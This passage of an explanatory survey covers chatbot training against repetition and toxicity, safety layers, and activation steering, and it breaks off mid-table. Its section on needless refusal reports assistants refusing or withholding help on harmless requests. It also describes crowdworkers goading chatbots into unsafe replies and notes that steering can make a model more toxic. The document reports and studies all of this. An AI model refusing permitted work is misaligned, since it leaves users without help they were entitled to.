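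This training has two versions. The token-level version uses human text and penalises the model for predicting any earlier word, unless that word comes next in the text. The sequence-level version has the model write a passage, then penalises the words in repeated phrases. This addresses repetition more directly, because the repetition occurs in the model's own text.

The team tested both penalties on Wikipedia articles rather than conversations. With greedy decoding, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in the ordinary model's text were repeats. The token-level penalty cut this to 28.3%, and 1,500 further updates that included the sequence-level penalty cut it to 5.8%. With beam search, the retrained model's share was 1.3%, close to the 0.6% in human text. Perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. In one sample, the ordinary model wrote "We're going to crash" over and over, while the retrained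 one described an order to abandon ship.

Crowdworkers found the retrained model's text more natural than the ordinary model's in 82% of comparisons. They also preferred it to nucleus sampling (59%) and to blocking repeated phrases (60%), but these two results could be due to chance. A small group of language researchers preferred it to both alternatives more often, in 83% and 74% of comparisons.

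A weakness of the token-level version is that some of the probability it takes from one word can go to irrelevant words, as *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) points out. Welleck and colleagues' own calculation shows that, with the penalty at full weight, if an unwanted word has a probability above 0.5, a training step raises the score of every other word, including those that don't fit.

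### Unlikelihood in conversation

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) applied the method to chatbots in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*. They started from a transformer trained on about 2.2 billion Reddit examples and penalised several faults one by one.

Repetition within a reply was the easiest fault to remove. On questions that call for long answers, 61.7% of the word sequences in the ordinary model's replies were repeats, compared with 5.5% after training and 1.0% in people's replies. Human judges preferred the answers the model gave after training.

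Copying was harder to reduce. In conversations based on Wikipedia, 44.1% of the ordinary model's word sequences came straight from the supplied facts or earlier turns, compared with 16.0% of people's. A penalty on copying lowered the model's figure to 22.9%, but repetition within replies rose from 1.4% to 3.7%. Penalising both faults gave 31.3% copying and 0.9% repetition, so adding the repetition penalty reversed part of the reduction in copying.

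For dullness, the team penalised words that the chatbot used more often than people do. The weight on each word $w$ was

$$\beta(w) = p_{\text{model}}(w)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{model}}(w)}{p_{\text{human}}(w)},$$

where the two probabilities are the word's shares of the chatbot's text and of human text. If "great" makes up 4% of the chatbot's words and 2% of people's, its weight is about 0.028. When the shares match, the weight is zero. Like the best settings in See and colleagues' experiments, this aims for the human level of a property rather than the most extreme one.

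In small talk between crowdworkers, a group of very common words made up 40.0% of human text but 49.1% of the chatbot's. The strongest penalty reduced the chatbot's share to 39.9%, but perplexity rose from 11.4 to 14.4. Most of the probability moved to moderately common words. The rarest words rose only from 6.8% to 7.3% of the chatbot's text, compared with 10% of human text. When people chose which chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time, they preferred the penalised versions at both strengths tested.

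A program can find repeated or overused words by counting, but people have to label other faults, such as self-contradiction. In an example from Li, Roller and colleagues, a speaker had said that they didn't like running. The ordinary model rated "I love running" as more likely than "I despise running", with perplexities of 25.5 and 29.9. Training on labelled contradictions changed these to 226.9 and 9.4, and raised perplexity on ordinary small talk only from 11.4 to 11.9. The researchers did not test insults, which also need labels from people, but three later methods learn from such labels.

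### Learning from labelled insults

Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, attach a second output to the network. The first output gives the usual probability of each next word. The second, a classifier, estimates for each word the probability that the text would be acceptable if it continued that way. At use, the system combines them:

$$p(w) \propto p_{\text{LM}}(w)\; p_{\text{class}}(\text{acceptable} \mid w)^{\gamma}.$$

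Suppose the reply so far is "You are an", and the next word is "idiot", with an ordinary probability of 0.3, or "inspiration", with 0.1. If the classifier's estimates are 0.5 and 0.95 and $\gamma$ is 5, the products are about 0.009 and 0.077, so "inspiration" scores higher. (The probabilities and estimates are invented, but 5 was the best setting for $\gamma$ in the safety test.) DIRECTOR is a form of weighted decoding in which the network learns the weights from labelled examples. Because the classifier and the language model share most of the network, adding the classifier only raises the time per reply from 0.23 seconds to about 0.32, whereas an earlier method with a separate classifier took about two seconds.

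The team tested DIRECTOR on a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot, using offensive comments from Wikipedia discussions as prompts. The share of replies that a safety classifier accepted rose from 60.7% to 90.3%, while overlap with human replies in ordinary small talk hardly changed. Human judges also found DIRECTOR safer, though they were stricter than the classifier. Of 150 replies from each system, they judged 107 of DIRECTOR's safe (71%) and 54 of the original BlenderBot's (36%).

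DIRECTOR can also learn to avoid repetition from labels generated by a program that marks repeated phrases. In a next-sentence prediction task, it cut GPT-2's combined score for repeats of one to five words from 74.8 to 20.5. Sequence-level unlikelihood did somewhat better, at 16.3, and blocking repeated three-word phrases scored 21.0. Part of DIRECTOR's gain came from shorter outputs, which fell from an average of 51 tokens to 30. A version made to produce outputs of 52 tokens scored 36.0.

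DIRECTOR reduced both faults, but in separate models. Arora and colleagues left training one model against several faults at once to future work. They also noticed that the safer replies could become more generic, although they added that this might be a good way to answer abuse.

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, leave the network's structure alone. Unlikelihood training identifies the wrong word without naming a better one. The Cringe loss draws a replacement from the words that the model itself ranks highest, then trains the model to score it above the wrong word. If $s^-$ is the wrong word's raw score and $s^+$ the replacement's, the penalty is

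$$\log\big(1 + e^{\,s^- - s^+}\big).$$

If the wrong word scores 5 and the replacement scores 3, the penalty is about 2.13. If training reverses the two scores, the penalty falls to 0.13. The model then writes new replies, a classifier labels them safe or unsafe, and training starts again with the enlarged set.

The original BlenderBot replied safely to 59.4% of offensive Wikipedia comments. This rose to 86.7% with unlikelihood training, 95.2% with DIRECTOR, 94.5% after one round of Cringe training, and 99.9% after a second round. The last figure is inflated because the classifier that scored the test had also labelled the extra training replies. Cringe also did better when the replies were scored with Perspective, which was not used in training.

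The sample replies suggest that retraining made the chatbot's responses to abuse repetitive. It answered three different abusive messages with "I'm sorry to hear that" or "I'm sorry you feel that way", and in one case it then asked whether the user had any pets. Adolphs and colleagues checked whether the chatbot was becoming generic by comparing its replies with human ones in ordinary small talk, and the score rose slightly, from 15.9 to 16.6. But that check doesn't cover replies to abuse, where sameness would be most likely to appear. Counting how often the chatbot gave its most common reply to the offensive messages would have been a better test.

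### Comparing whole replies

Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Click*, score whole replies instead of single words. Their chatbot writes 20 replies to a message, and a classifier sorts them into safe and unsafe. Training then takes pairs of one safe reply $y^+$ and one unsafe reply $y^-$ and adds the penalty

$$\max\big(0,\; m + \log p(y^- \mid x) - \log p(y^+ \mid x)\big).$$

The margin $m$ was 20 in the toxicity test. If the unsafe reply has a log-probability of −30 and the safe one −35, the penalty is 25. The penalty reaches zero when the safe reply's log-probability is 20 higher than the unsafe one's. The method doesn't specify which words must change, so the model can lower the probability of the insult without changing the probabilities of "you" and "are".

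Click pairs each unsafe reply with the most likely safe reply among those less likely than the unsafe one. If the safe reply were already much more likely, the model would have little to learn from the pair, and if it were much less likely, it might be clumsy and training would promote clumsy text. Random pairing did slightly worse.

The test used conversations in which people had tried to goad chatbots into unsafe replies. Each model generated 25 replies to every message, and the table shows how often at least one was toxic. Distinct-2 measures the variety of word pairs among the 25 replies. A larger BlenderBot computed the perplexity.

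| Training | At least one toxic reply in 25 | Distinct-2 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe examples only | 45.0% | 0.40 | 5.2 |
| Unlikelihood | 45.3% | 0.42 | 6.3 |
| Cringe | 43.7% | 0.42 | 9.1 |
| DIRECTOR | 16.4% | 0.26 | 7.9 |
| Click, random pairs | 10.5% | 0.49 | 6.5 |
| Click | 8.4% | 0.49 | 6.5 |

DIRECTOR made the chatbot's replies safer but less varied, while Click's were the safest and most varied. Of these methods, Click provides the strongest evidence that a chatbot can avoid toxic replies without giving the same few safe ones. Again, the classifier that labelled the training replies also scored the test, but human judges agreed that Click's replies were less toxic than those of the other methods. The judges saw little difference in fluency or relevance. Zheng and colleagues also report that Click outperformed strong alternatives on a separate task, reducing repetition.

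Cringe does much worse here than in its own team's experiments, partly because 25 attempts are a harder test than one. If every message carried the same risk, a 43.7% chance of at least one toxic reply in 25 would mean that only 2.3% of replies were toxic. The true average is probably higher, since some messages are more provocative than others. A chatbot can therefore look safe when tested once per message and still give a toxic reply to a user who keeps trying. The messages also came from a different source, so the two results don't directly conflict.

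Khalatbari and colleagues train one copy of a chatbot on safe conversations and another on toxic ones, then use both as examples for a third, which is trained to match the first copy's word probabilities and differ from the second's. They report up to four times less toxicity, and replies that are more fluent and engaging than those of the chatbots they compared it with. The first two copies aren't needed after training, so replies take no longer to generate.

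### Training against repeated moves

All these methods penalise words or sentences, but a chatbot can repeat itself in new words. The older models that Zhan and colleagues studied reused comforting moves, such as giving advice, from one reply to the next about twice as often as people did. The team calls this "tactic stickiness".

Standard measures mostly miss the repetition in the models' replies. Consecutive replies shared 9% to 12% of their word pairs for the models and 2% for people, so this measure catches some repeated phrasing. A measure that compares meanings through embeddings gave 0.86 for the models and 0.87 for people, which would suggest almost no difference.

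Part of the gap reflects how often the models make certain moves overall. They gave advice in 64% to 89% of their replies, and a model that gave advice in 80% of replies at random would still repeat it in the next reply 80% of the time. But the models were also much more likely to make a move if they had just made it, while people's previous turn had little influence on their next one.

Users may mind the reuse. Across 69 conversations, those with more reuse got lower ratings for willingness to use the assistant again (a correlation of −0.29). This is weak evidence, because the team tested eight such correlations and only this one was statistically significant.

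Their remedy is Multi-turn Inter-tactic Novelty Training (MINT), which uses reinforcement learning. A classifier labels the moves in each sentence of a reply. If $Q_t(k)$ is the share of move $k$ in the new reply and $P_{t-1}(k)$ its share in the previous one, the novelty reward is

$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{10} Q_t(k)\,\log\frac{Q_t(k)}{P_{t-1}(k)},$$

with an upper limit of 5. A small amount added to every count avoids division by zero. Suppose the previous reply consisted of two sentences of advice. Two more sentences of advice earn 0, one of advice and one question earn about 0.64, and two questions earn about 2.03.

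A reward for novelty alone would favour replies that change the subject, so MINT adds a quality reward from a model trained on more than 36,000 comparisons of counselling replies. The team trained two small Qwen models and tested them on 50 conversations. Another language model rated the empathy of their replies from 1 to 5.

| | Moves reused, 4B model | Empathy, 4B | Moves reused, 1.7B model | Empathy, 1.7B |
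|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to be empathetic | 57% | 3.75 | 51% | 3.60 |
| Told which moves it had used | 40% | 3.78 | 40% | 3.89 |
| Quality reward only | 67% | 4.62 | 65% | 4.42 |
| MINT | 42% | 4.67 | 51% | 4.54 |

Rewarding quality alone made the models more repetitive. Adding a reward for novelty reversed this in the larger model, where reuse fell by 26.3% compared with the plain instruction. In the smaller model, reuse only returned to its starting level. Listing the earlier moves in the prompt reduced reuse at least as much in both models without any training, so MINT's advantage is that it combines less reuse with higher empathy scores.

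Those scores need some caution because the judge may simply favor long replies. MINT's replies averaged about 170 words, compared with 70 to 75 with the plain instruction and 21 for people, whose replies the judge rated lowest, at 2.90. As with the prompts, the team tested MINT only in conversations where people had written the earlier replies.

The results of two variants depended heavily on what exactly the reward measured. Rewarding variety in individual words left reuse at 57% in the larger model, the same as with the plain instruction. Rewarding a wide range of moves within each reply, instead of a change from the previous reply, raised reuse to 86%. That model used almost nine of the ten moves in every reply, so it had hardly any new ones left for the next. It also talked about itself far more.

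## Do limits on toxicity make replies evasive?

Some chatbots trained against insults gave much the same apology in reply to quite different abusive messages. Other limits on toxicity produce evasive replies by design, such as changing the subject to avoid giving offense. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) compared how several such limits affected safety and engagingness, mostly using the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot. They conclude that a chatbot can be much safer without being less engaging.

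BlenderBot needed some limit on toxic replies. When a user described making fun of old people for being gross, it answered "Old people are gross, I agree" and changed the subject to its dogs.

### Cleaning or labelling the data

The simplest limit is to remove offensive text before training. Xu and colleagues tried this on smaller models, with 400 million parameters, trained on Reddit. One version excluded every exchange where a classifier flagged the message or the reply, leaving 70% of the data. Another excluded all users who had more than 12% of their posts flagged, leaving only 30%.

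The classifier flagged 15.9% of the replies from a model trained on all the data. Removing authors from the training data lowered this to 11.1%, and removing exchanges instead lowered it to 5.8%. Removing authors worked less well even though it discarded more text, probably because many people who are usually polite are sometimes offensive. Perplexity on human replies barely changed. But a model trained on clean data has never seen how people respond to abuse, and because these models often copy from the conversation, it might repeat a user's insult.

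A safety token is a control token that marks replies as safe or unsafe, so the offensive text can stay in the training data. On a small model, setting the token to safe lowered the share of flagged replies from 16.1% to 6.1%, and setting it to unsafe raised the share to 74.4%. A label for a calm style lowered the share to 3.8%. On the larger BlenderBot, which learned the tokens in its last stage of training, the share fell only from 10.0% to 8.0%.

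Neither method makes a chatbot evasive in an obvious way, because both still train it to imitate real replies. But nobody rated how engaging these models were. The only evidence on quality is that their replies overlapped with human replies about as much as before.

### Changing the subject

A safety layer is a classifier that checks both the user's message and the chatbot's proposed reply. If it flags either, the system replaces the reply. Xu and colleagues tried two replacements, a canned reply that began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say" and a change of subject to one of 1,087 harmless topics, picked at random. After the remark about old people, for example, the system offered to talk about the musician Gary Numan.

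Such a layer works only as well as its classifier. To train a better one, the team collected 5,784 conversations in which crowdworkers tried to goad chatbots into unsafe replies. Many of them began by swearing, which existing classifiers already caught. When the team suggested asking open questions about sensitive subjects instead, the crowdworkers wrote fewer offensive messages and got more unsafe replies. On new conversations of this kind, the resulting classifier had an F1 score of 0.81, compared with about 0.6 for classifiers trained on older data.

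A safety layer needs a second network, and anyone who downloads an open model can simply leave the layer out. The team therefore also tried to build the change of subject into the chatbot itself, a method they call baked-in safety. It uses the classifier only to prepare the training data. For a message $x$ and a recorded reply $y$, the chatbot learns to produce

$$\tilde{y} = \begin{cases} y & \text{if the classifier accepts both } x \text{ and } y,\\ s & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

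where $s$ is a change of subject. Training is otherwise the same as before. The developer chooses how much weight to give the altered examples, and this weight determines how evasive the chatbot becomes. The table shows its replies to Reddit conversations.

| Weight on altered examples | Flagged as offensive | Changes of subject |
|---|---|---|
| No altered examples | 10.0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 7.5% | 0.2% |
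| 0.5 | 3.3% | 29.3% |
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.9% | 66.1% |

For every hundred replies at the highest weight, the chatbot gave about nine fewer offensive ones but changed the subject 66 times. Many of those 66 replies would have passed the classifier anyway. In polite conversations between crowdworkers, the same chatbot changed the subject 0.2% of the time. The method therefore makes a chatbot much more evasive in rough conversations than in polite ones.

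### Safe when provoked, engaging when not

To measure safety, Xu and colleagues had each system write the next reply in 180 conversations where crowdworkers had goaded a chatbot. Three people judged each reply. To measure engagingness, they had other people chat normally with each system. Raters then read pairs of these chats, one with the limited chatbot and one with plain BlenderBot, and chose the partner they would prefer for a long conversation. A score of 50% means raters chose the two equally often.

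| Limit | Safe when provoked | Preferred to plain BlenderBot | Changes of subject in normal chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – | – |
| Layer trained on older data | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Layer trained on goading | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| Layer that avoids sensitive topics | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |
| Layers for goading and topics together | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |
| Baked-in changes of subject | 75.6% | 46% | 0% |
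| Baked-in canned reply | not tested | 40% | not reported |

Only two of the engagingness scores, 37% and 40%, differ reliably from a tie. A layer that steered away from politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and relationships, and so interrupted one reply in twelve, scored 37%. Combining it with the layer trained on goading raised the score to 51%, which Xu and colleagues could not explain. The combination's lead in safety is four replies out of 180. The canned reply scored 40%. The team suggests that a change of subject, by contrast, at least gives people something to talk about.

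Evasion didn't guarantee safety either. A version of BlenderBot trained from the start to change the subject did so in 97.2% of its replies to Reddit conversations. But when people tried to provoke it, only 68.3% of its replies were safe, a smaller share than for the version in the table.

The study offers only limited evidence that safety and engagingness need not conflict. The layer trained on goading made BlenderBot far safer, and raters liked it about as much as before. But in normal chats the layer changed the subject in only 0.3% of replies, so a chat with seven replies from the chatbot had about a 2% chance of including even one change of subject. The raters were therefore mostly comparing BlenderBot with itself. Nobody rated how engaging the chatbot was in the provoked conversations, where the layer changed the subject more often.

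The narrower conclusion that a good classifier can stop most offensive replies while hardly ever interrupting polite small talk is still useful. It doesn't cover people who want to discuss racism or an illness and may trigger the classifier without meaning any harm. The 94.4% figure also calls for some caution, because the team collected the layer's training conversations in the same way as the test conversations. Even this layer let through a reply in which the chatbot said it lived in the United States and hated it there.

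Changing the subject may sometimes be the best response to deliberate abuse. Xu and colleagues review earlier experiments, with mixed results. In one, users repeated offensive behavior least often when the chatbot avoided the remark and addressed them by name. In another, people preferred a chatbot that responded to abuse with some feeling over one that avoided the subject or retaliated. In a third, the most suitable response depended on the type of offense.

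### Politely agreeing with a bigot

A chatbot can agree with a user's offensive remark even if it neither changes the subject nor insults anyone. *Just Say No* found that DialoGPT and GPT-3 were both nearly twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. In the paper's Reddit threads, 42% of people's replies to offensive comments agreed with them, compared with 13% of replies to safe comments. The researchers suspect that people who dislike an offensive comment tend not to answer it. Likelihood training uses only the replies people wrote, so it would miss this silent disapproval.

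The researchers tried two ways to control this in DialoGPT. The first was to train it further on replies that classifiers had labelled as both safe and neutral (taking no side). The second was to use control tokens for the same two properties. Two people then judged replies to 250 offensive threads, and a third settled disagreements.

| Chatbot | Agrees | Disagrees | Offensive | Plausible reply |
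|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 21.2% | 7.2% | 26.0% | 65.2% |
| Trained further on safe, neutral replies | 17.2% | 8.4% | 18.4% | 77.2% |
| Control tokens | 21.6% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 84.0% |
| BlenderBot | 26.0% | 14.4% | 13.6% | 91.2% |

Further training did best among the controls, cutting agreement by 19% and offensive replies by 29% relative to plain DialoGPT. But the drop in agreement is only ten replies out of 250, so it could be due to chance.

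BlenderBot, which had learned from polite conversations, was the least offensive but agreed the most, often with openings like "I know right?". 26.0% of its replies agreed with an offensive comment and only 13.6% were offensive, so at least 12.4% agreed without being judged offensive. Training DialoGPT on only safe replies had a similar effect. Classifiers labeled 16.0% of its replies as offensive, down from 29.6%, and 18.4% as agreeing, up from 13.8%. Training a chatbot to be polite seems to also teach it to agree with comments it should object to.

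None of these controls trained the chatbot to object. The researchers left disagreement out of the training because they found, in millions of threads, only about 10,000 replies that clearly disagreed. They would rather chatbots answer offensive remarks with calm counterarguments than stop responding.

A later method reduced offensive replies much further, but mostly by making the chatbot noncommittal. Kwak, Kim and Hwang (2022), in *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space*, added one layer to an existing model and used it to score each candidate word twice, once with a label for harmless text and once with a label for toxic text. If the first score $o$ is lower than the second, $o_{\text{tox}}$, the word's final score is

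$$o' = o + \alpha\,(o - o_{\text{tox}}).$$

Suppose "idiot" scores 1 with the harmless label and 4 with the toxic one. If $\alpha$ is 2, its final score is −5, and the model will almost never choose it. Words that score at least as high with the harmless label as with the toxic one keep their harmless-label score.

On threads from *Just Say No*, this method cut DialoGPT's offensive replies from 64.2% to 6.8%, but raised the share of replies that took no position from 38.2% to 60.4%. Disagreement fell from 11.6% to 0.8%, which Kwak and colleagues count as an improvement, though a user who has just insulted a minority might need to hear some disagreement. Classifiers produced all these figures, and the stance classifier in *Just Say No* tended to label too many replies neutral, so the true shift may be smaller.

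### Apologies on request

Users can tell a chatbot that it has said something offensive, but early chatbots responded badly to such feedback. When someone told BlenderBot there was no need to attack people for thinking differently, it denied attacking anyone and added, "I think you're a loser." In *SaFeRDialogues*, Ung, Xu and Boureau (2021) tried to train it to respond graciously. They took conversation excerpts that ended in an unsafe remark, then asked one crowdworker to object to the remark and another to reply graciously. Checking the results left them with 7,881 conversations, and they trained BlenderBot on these together with ordinary small talk.

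Plain BlenderBot apologized in 19.2% of its replies to feedback, compared with about 90% for the retrained version. BlenderBot with a safety layer usually ignored the feedback and suggested a new topic, but raters still judged nearly 10% of its replies to be attacks. Raters chose the retrained version over the one with a safety layer 81% of the time when asked which reply was more likely to lead to a civil conversation.

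They also found the apologies more engaging than the safety layer's replies, by 65% to 35%. Against plain BlenderBot, the margin was 61% to 39%, which could be due to chance. So apologizing does seem more engaging than changing the subject, but it isn't clearly more engaging than using no control at all.

The apologies were also repetitive. Five stock replies made up 85% of what the retrained chatbot said after feedback, and all five contained the words "I'm sorry, I", which occurred in only 2% of the crowdworkers' replies. Raters could not notice the repetition because they compared single replies. The most frequent reply ended "thanks for letting me know, I will reflect on that", but Ung and colleagues point out that the chatbot learned nothing from the feedback and would make the same offensive remark again.

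In normal chat, the retrained version was about as engaging as before and rarely apologized, but it had trouble telling who had caused offense. When the chatbot mentioned that American women could not vote until 1920, a user called this sexist, and the chatbot apologized as if it had been responsible.

### Showing the model how to object

A developer can give a model examples instead of retraining it. *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* (Meade, Gella and colleagues, 2023) drew these examples from about 42,000 conversations in which people had responded constructively to offensive or troubling remarks. For each new message, the system added the ten most similar conversations to the model's input. If a user made a sexist remark, the input would include people's responses to other sexist remarks.

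The table compares this with two kinds of training on OPT, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters. The messages came from a dataset designed to provoke unsafe replies. The relevance figure is the share of replies that another model classified as fitting the message.

| Version | Safe | Relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Plain OPT | 57.8% | 88.0% |
| Ten examples in the input | 77.6% | 87.0% |
| Trained on safe replies | 74.2% | 73.5% |
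| DIRECTOR | 79.8% | 72.0% |

DIRECTOR, the network with a built-in classifier for each word, was slightly safer, but its replies were much less relevant. When a user claimed that Chinese people would cheat at anything, DIRECTOR answered, "Your opinion is quite wrong," an objection that would fit almost any opinion. OPT, given examples in its input, also objected, replying that not all Chinese people were cheats and asking the user to be less negative.

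Meade and colleagues say that making replies safer didn't make them less engaging. Their human ratings, which compared replies from a larger OPT with and without examples, support this for only one of two datasets. On the provocative messages, raters found the version with examples more engaging in 54% of comparisons and the plain version in 27%. On messages from the same collection as the examples, they found the plain version more engaging, by 46% to 35%, although they overwhelmingly found the version with examples more constructive. Perhaps the replies closest to the examples sounded like lectures.

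Replies to different messages also became more alike. Their overlap, measured by comparing them with one another using BLEU, rose from 5.6 to 12.3 on a scale from 0 to 100. Giving a model good examples keeps it from staying silent or changing the subject, but it may still object in much the same way each time.

### Who gets interrupted?

A classifier may wrongly flag some people's ordinary speech more often than others'. Xu and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and others, which found that features of African American English are associated with toxicity in common hate-speech datasets. If the people who label the data mistake friendly wording in a dialect for rudeness, the classifier learns to treat that wording as a sign of toxicity.

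The effect adds up over a conversation because a safety layer checks every message from the user. As an invented example, suppose it wrongly flags 2% of messages in one dialect and 4% in another. Over 20 harmless messages, speakers of the first dialect have a 33% chance of at least one needless change of subject, and speakers of the second have a 56% chance. The system may therefore seem merely cautious to speakers of the first dialect but seem to avoid talking to speakers of the second.

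As one remedy, Sap's team told labellers the writer's likely dialect or race before they judged a text. Another team trained a classifier against a second network, itself trained to detect dialect, so that the classifier would rely on other features. Developers can also add harmless examples to the training data that mention groups or identities otherwise found mostly in abuse.

Turning the filter off could also hurt these users. A separate 2019 study found that dialogue systems gave more offensive replies when the same messages were written in African American English. These users may therefore need more protection from the chatbot and also face more false alarms from the filter. A developer would have to measure both false alarms and missed offensive replies for each dialect.

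Xu and colleagues' results can't settle the matter, because they didn't break down their ratings by dialect. Their labellers were all English speakers in the United States, and a reply counted as offensive only if several of them agreed that it was. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss remarks that offend only a minority. The evidence on datasets also comes mainly from social media posts, so the size of the effect in today's assistants is uncertain.

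### Needless refusal in current assistants

Current assistants are more likely to refuse a risky message than to suggest a random topic, which they rarely do. They sometimes also refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, a novelist might ask how a character could pick a lock and get a warning about burglary.

OpenAI introduced a method called safe-completions with GPT-5 in August 2025 to reduce this problem. Earlier safety training had largely taught models to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. Safe-completions training is based on the reply instead, and rewards the model for being as helpful as possible while leaving out dangerous details. The novelist could then get a convincing scene without a usable guide to a particular lock. The method suits requests that could have a good or bad purpose, because the model doesn't have to guess which the user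 has in mind.

Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, tested whether assistants become more helpful when users explain themselves. They started from 398 requests that sound harmful but have a harmless purpose. In one, a user asks how to impersonate a celebrity on Instagram, then explains that the question is for a marketing course. For each request, the team listed about 18 pieces of harmless information that would help the user. One language model played the user, another checked how many of the listed pieces the assistant supplied, and a third scored the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5.

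The table shows five of the 14 models. The first three columns give the share of useful information supplied, and the last two give the share of conversations with at least one reply that scored 4 or more for harm.

| Model | First reply | Purpose stated at the start | After explanations | Harmful: first reply | Harmful: after explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 25.2% | 52.5% | 5.6% | 28.9% |
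| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 49.9% | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 65.4% | 4.3% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.6% | 72.1% | 74.8% | 7.8% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 75.2% | 9.4% | 65.0% |

All 14 models supplied more information when the user stated the purpose at the start, so a lack of knowledge had not held them back. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had misread the user's intentions. That probably explains part of the difference, but stating the purpose also makes it clearer what to include. If the user doesn't mention the marketing course, an assistant has little reason to discuss how brands imitate a celebrity's tone, even if it doesn't suspect bad intent.

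GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 supplied more in their first replies than most of the other models, and few of their replies were harmful. Safe-completions training aims for this result, but the benchmark compares finished models, so it can't isolate the effect of one training method.

How users responded to an unhelpful reply made a large difference to the next one. Explaining the purpose of the request raised the share of useful information in the next reply by 16.4 percentage points relative to the model's average. Asking again with the purpose included raised it by 14.9 points, but increased harmfulness more than twice as much. Complaints and rewordings that explained nothing lowered usefulness by 7.1 points without making the replies safer. A user who only complains that the model is too cautious may therefore get even less help.

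A strict first reply brought no lasting safety benefit. Conversations with explanations reached similar peaks of harmfulness, between 3.0 and 3.3 out of 5, whether the first reply was an outright refusal or mostly helpful. Harmfulness rose from the first reply partly because each peak is the score of the worst reply, and conversations averaged four replies. The share of harmful conversations rose by 4.3 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but by 55.6 for Qwen3-Next-80B.

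The explanations in this test were always honest. In real use, someone planning a fraud could also claim to be taking a marketing course, and the assistant usually can't check. A model that becomes more helpful after any plausible explanation will help some liars too, which is a reason to limit what the reply contains, whatever explanation the user gives.

Assistants can also seem responsive while repeating themselves. Zheng and colleagues measure redundancy as the share of a reply's useful items that earlier replies had already supplied. If a second reply covers ten items and six were in the first, its redundancy is 60%. GPT-5-mini had the highest redundancy of the 14 models and GPT-OSS-120B the lowest. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5-mini, which supplied the most in its first reply and so had more to repeat. GPT-OSS-120B's first reply contained almost nothing useful, so nearly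 everything it added later was new.

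## What does steering a model's internal activations cost?

The assistants in these tests learned during training when to help and when to hold back. With an open model, a developer can also change such behavior without training, by altering the model's internal activations. Madotto and colleagues did this to DialoGPT using a classifier, but their method took more than two minutes per token. Most current methods prepare one direction in advance and add it to the activations while the model writes, which takes almost no extra time. But steering can make the text less fluent and more repetitive, and it can change behaviors the developer didn't mean to change.

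### Finding a direction and adding it

Suppose a developer wants a model to write less toxic text. The developer runs a set of harmless texts and a set of toxic texts through the model and records the activations at one layer. Subtracting the average of the toxic set from the average of the harmless set gives the steering direction:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x),$$

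where $h(x)$ is the activation for text $x$, $D^+$ is the harmless set and $D^-$ is the toxic set. Many developers then rescale $v$ to a length of 1. As the model writes, software replaces the activation $h$ at that layer with

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

and the later layers continue from $h'$. The developer chooses the strength $\alpha$. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way, so the same direction can also make a model more toxic.

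An activation in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 2,304 numbers, but this example uses two invented ones. If the harmless average is (1, 5) and the toxic average is (4, 1), subtracting the toxic average from the harmless one gives (−3, 4), or (−0.6, 0.8) after rescaling to length 1. A token with the activation (3, 2) is nearer the toxic average. Steering with a strength of 3 adds 3 times the rescaled difference, which moves the activation to (1.2, 4.4), close to the harmless average. A strength of 20 moves it to (−9, 18), far from anything either set of texts produces.

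The later layers were trained on activations from ordinary text, so they may turn (−9, 18) into a badly chosen word. The model then predicts the next token from text that includes that word, with the same push applied again, so the errors accumulate. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Coin Flip Per Token* that the result can be incoherent or repetitive. Repetition is probably a particular risk because each repeat of a sentence makes the next repeat more likely, as Xu and colleagues showed.

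Too weak a push has its own problem. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, compare steering to the control of a machine. If $e$ is the gap between the current state and the target, ordinary steering applies a correction proportional to $e$. Such a correction always leaves part of the gap, and a stronger one leaves less but makes the system more likely to swing back and forth. They therefore add two terms at each layer $k$:

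$$u_k = K_p\, e_k + K_i \sum_{j \le k} e_j + K_d\,(e_k - e_{k-1}).$$

The integral term sums the gap over time, so it grows while a gap remains. The derivative term depends on how fast the gap is changing. In a small Qwen model, the proportional term alone left a lasting gap. Adding the integral term closed the gap but overshot the target first, and the derivative term reduced the overshoot.

### How much fluency is lost?

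Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity while it answered 200 ordinary requests. They built the steering direction with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation down into many features, most of which stand for one recognisable idea. They combined the directions of the ten features that differed most between 200 toxic and 200 neutral texts. The rest of the method is as described above.

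The table shows perplexity (lower usually means more fluent), the share of repeated three-word sequences, and distinct-2, which measures the variety of word pairs. Two language models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also served as judges, comparing each steered answer with the unsteered model's answer to the same request. A figure above 50% means the judge preferred the steered answer more often.

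| Method | Perplexity | Repeated trigrams | Distinct-2 | Preferred by GPT-5 mini | Preferred by Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.0 | 0.01 | 0.91 | – | – |
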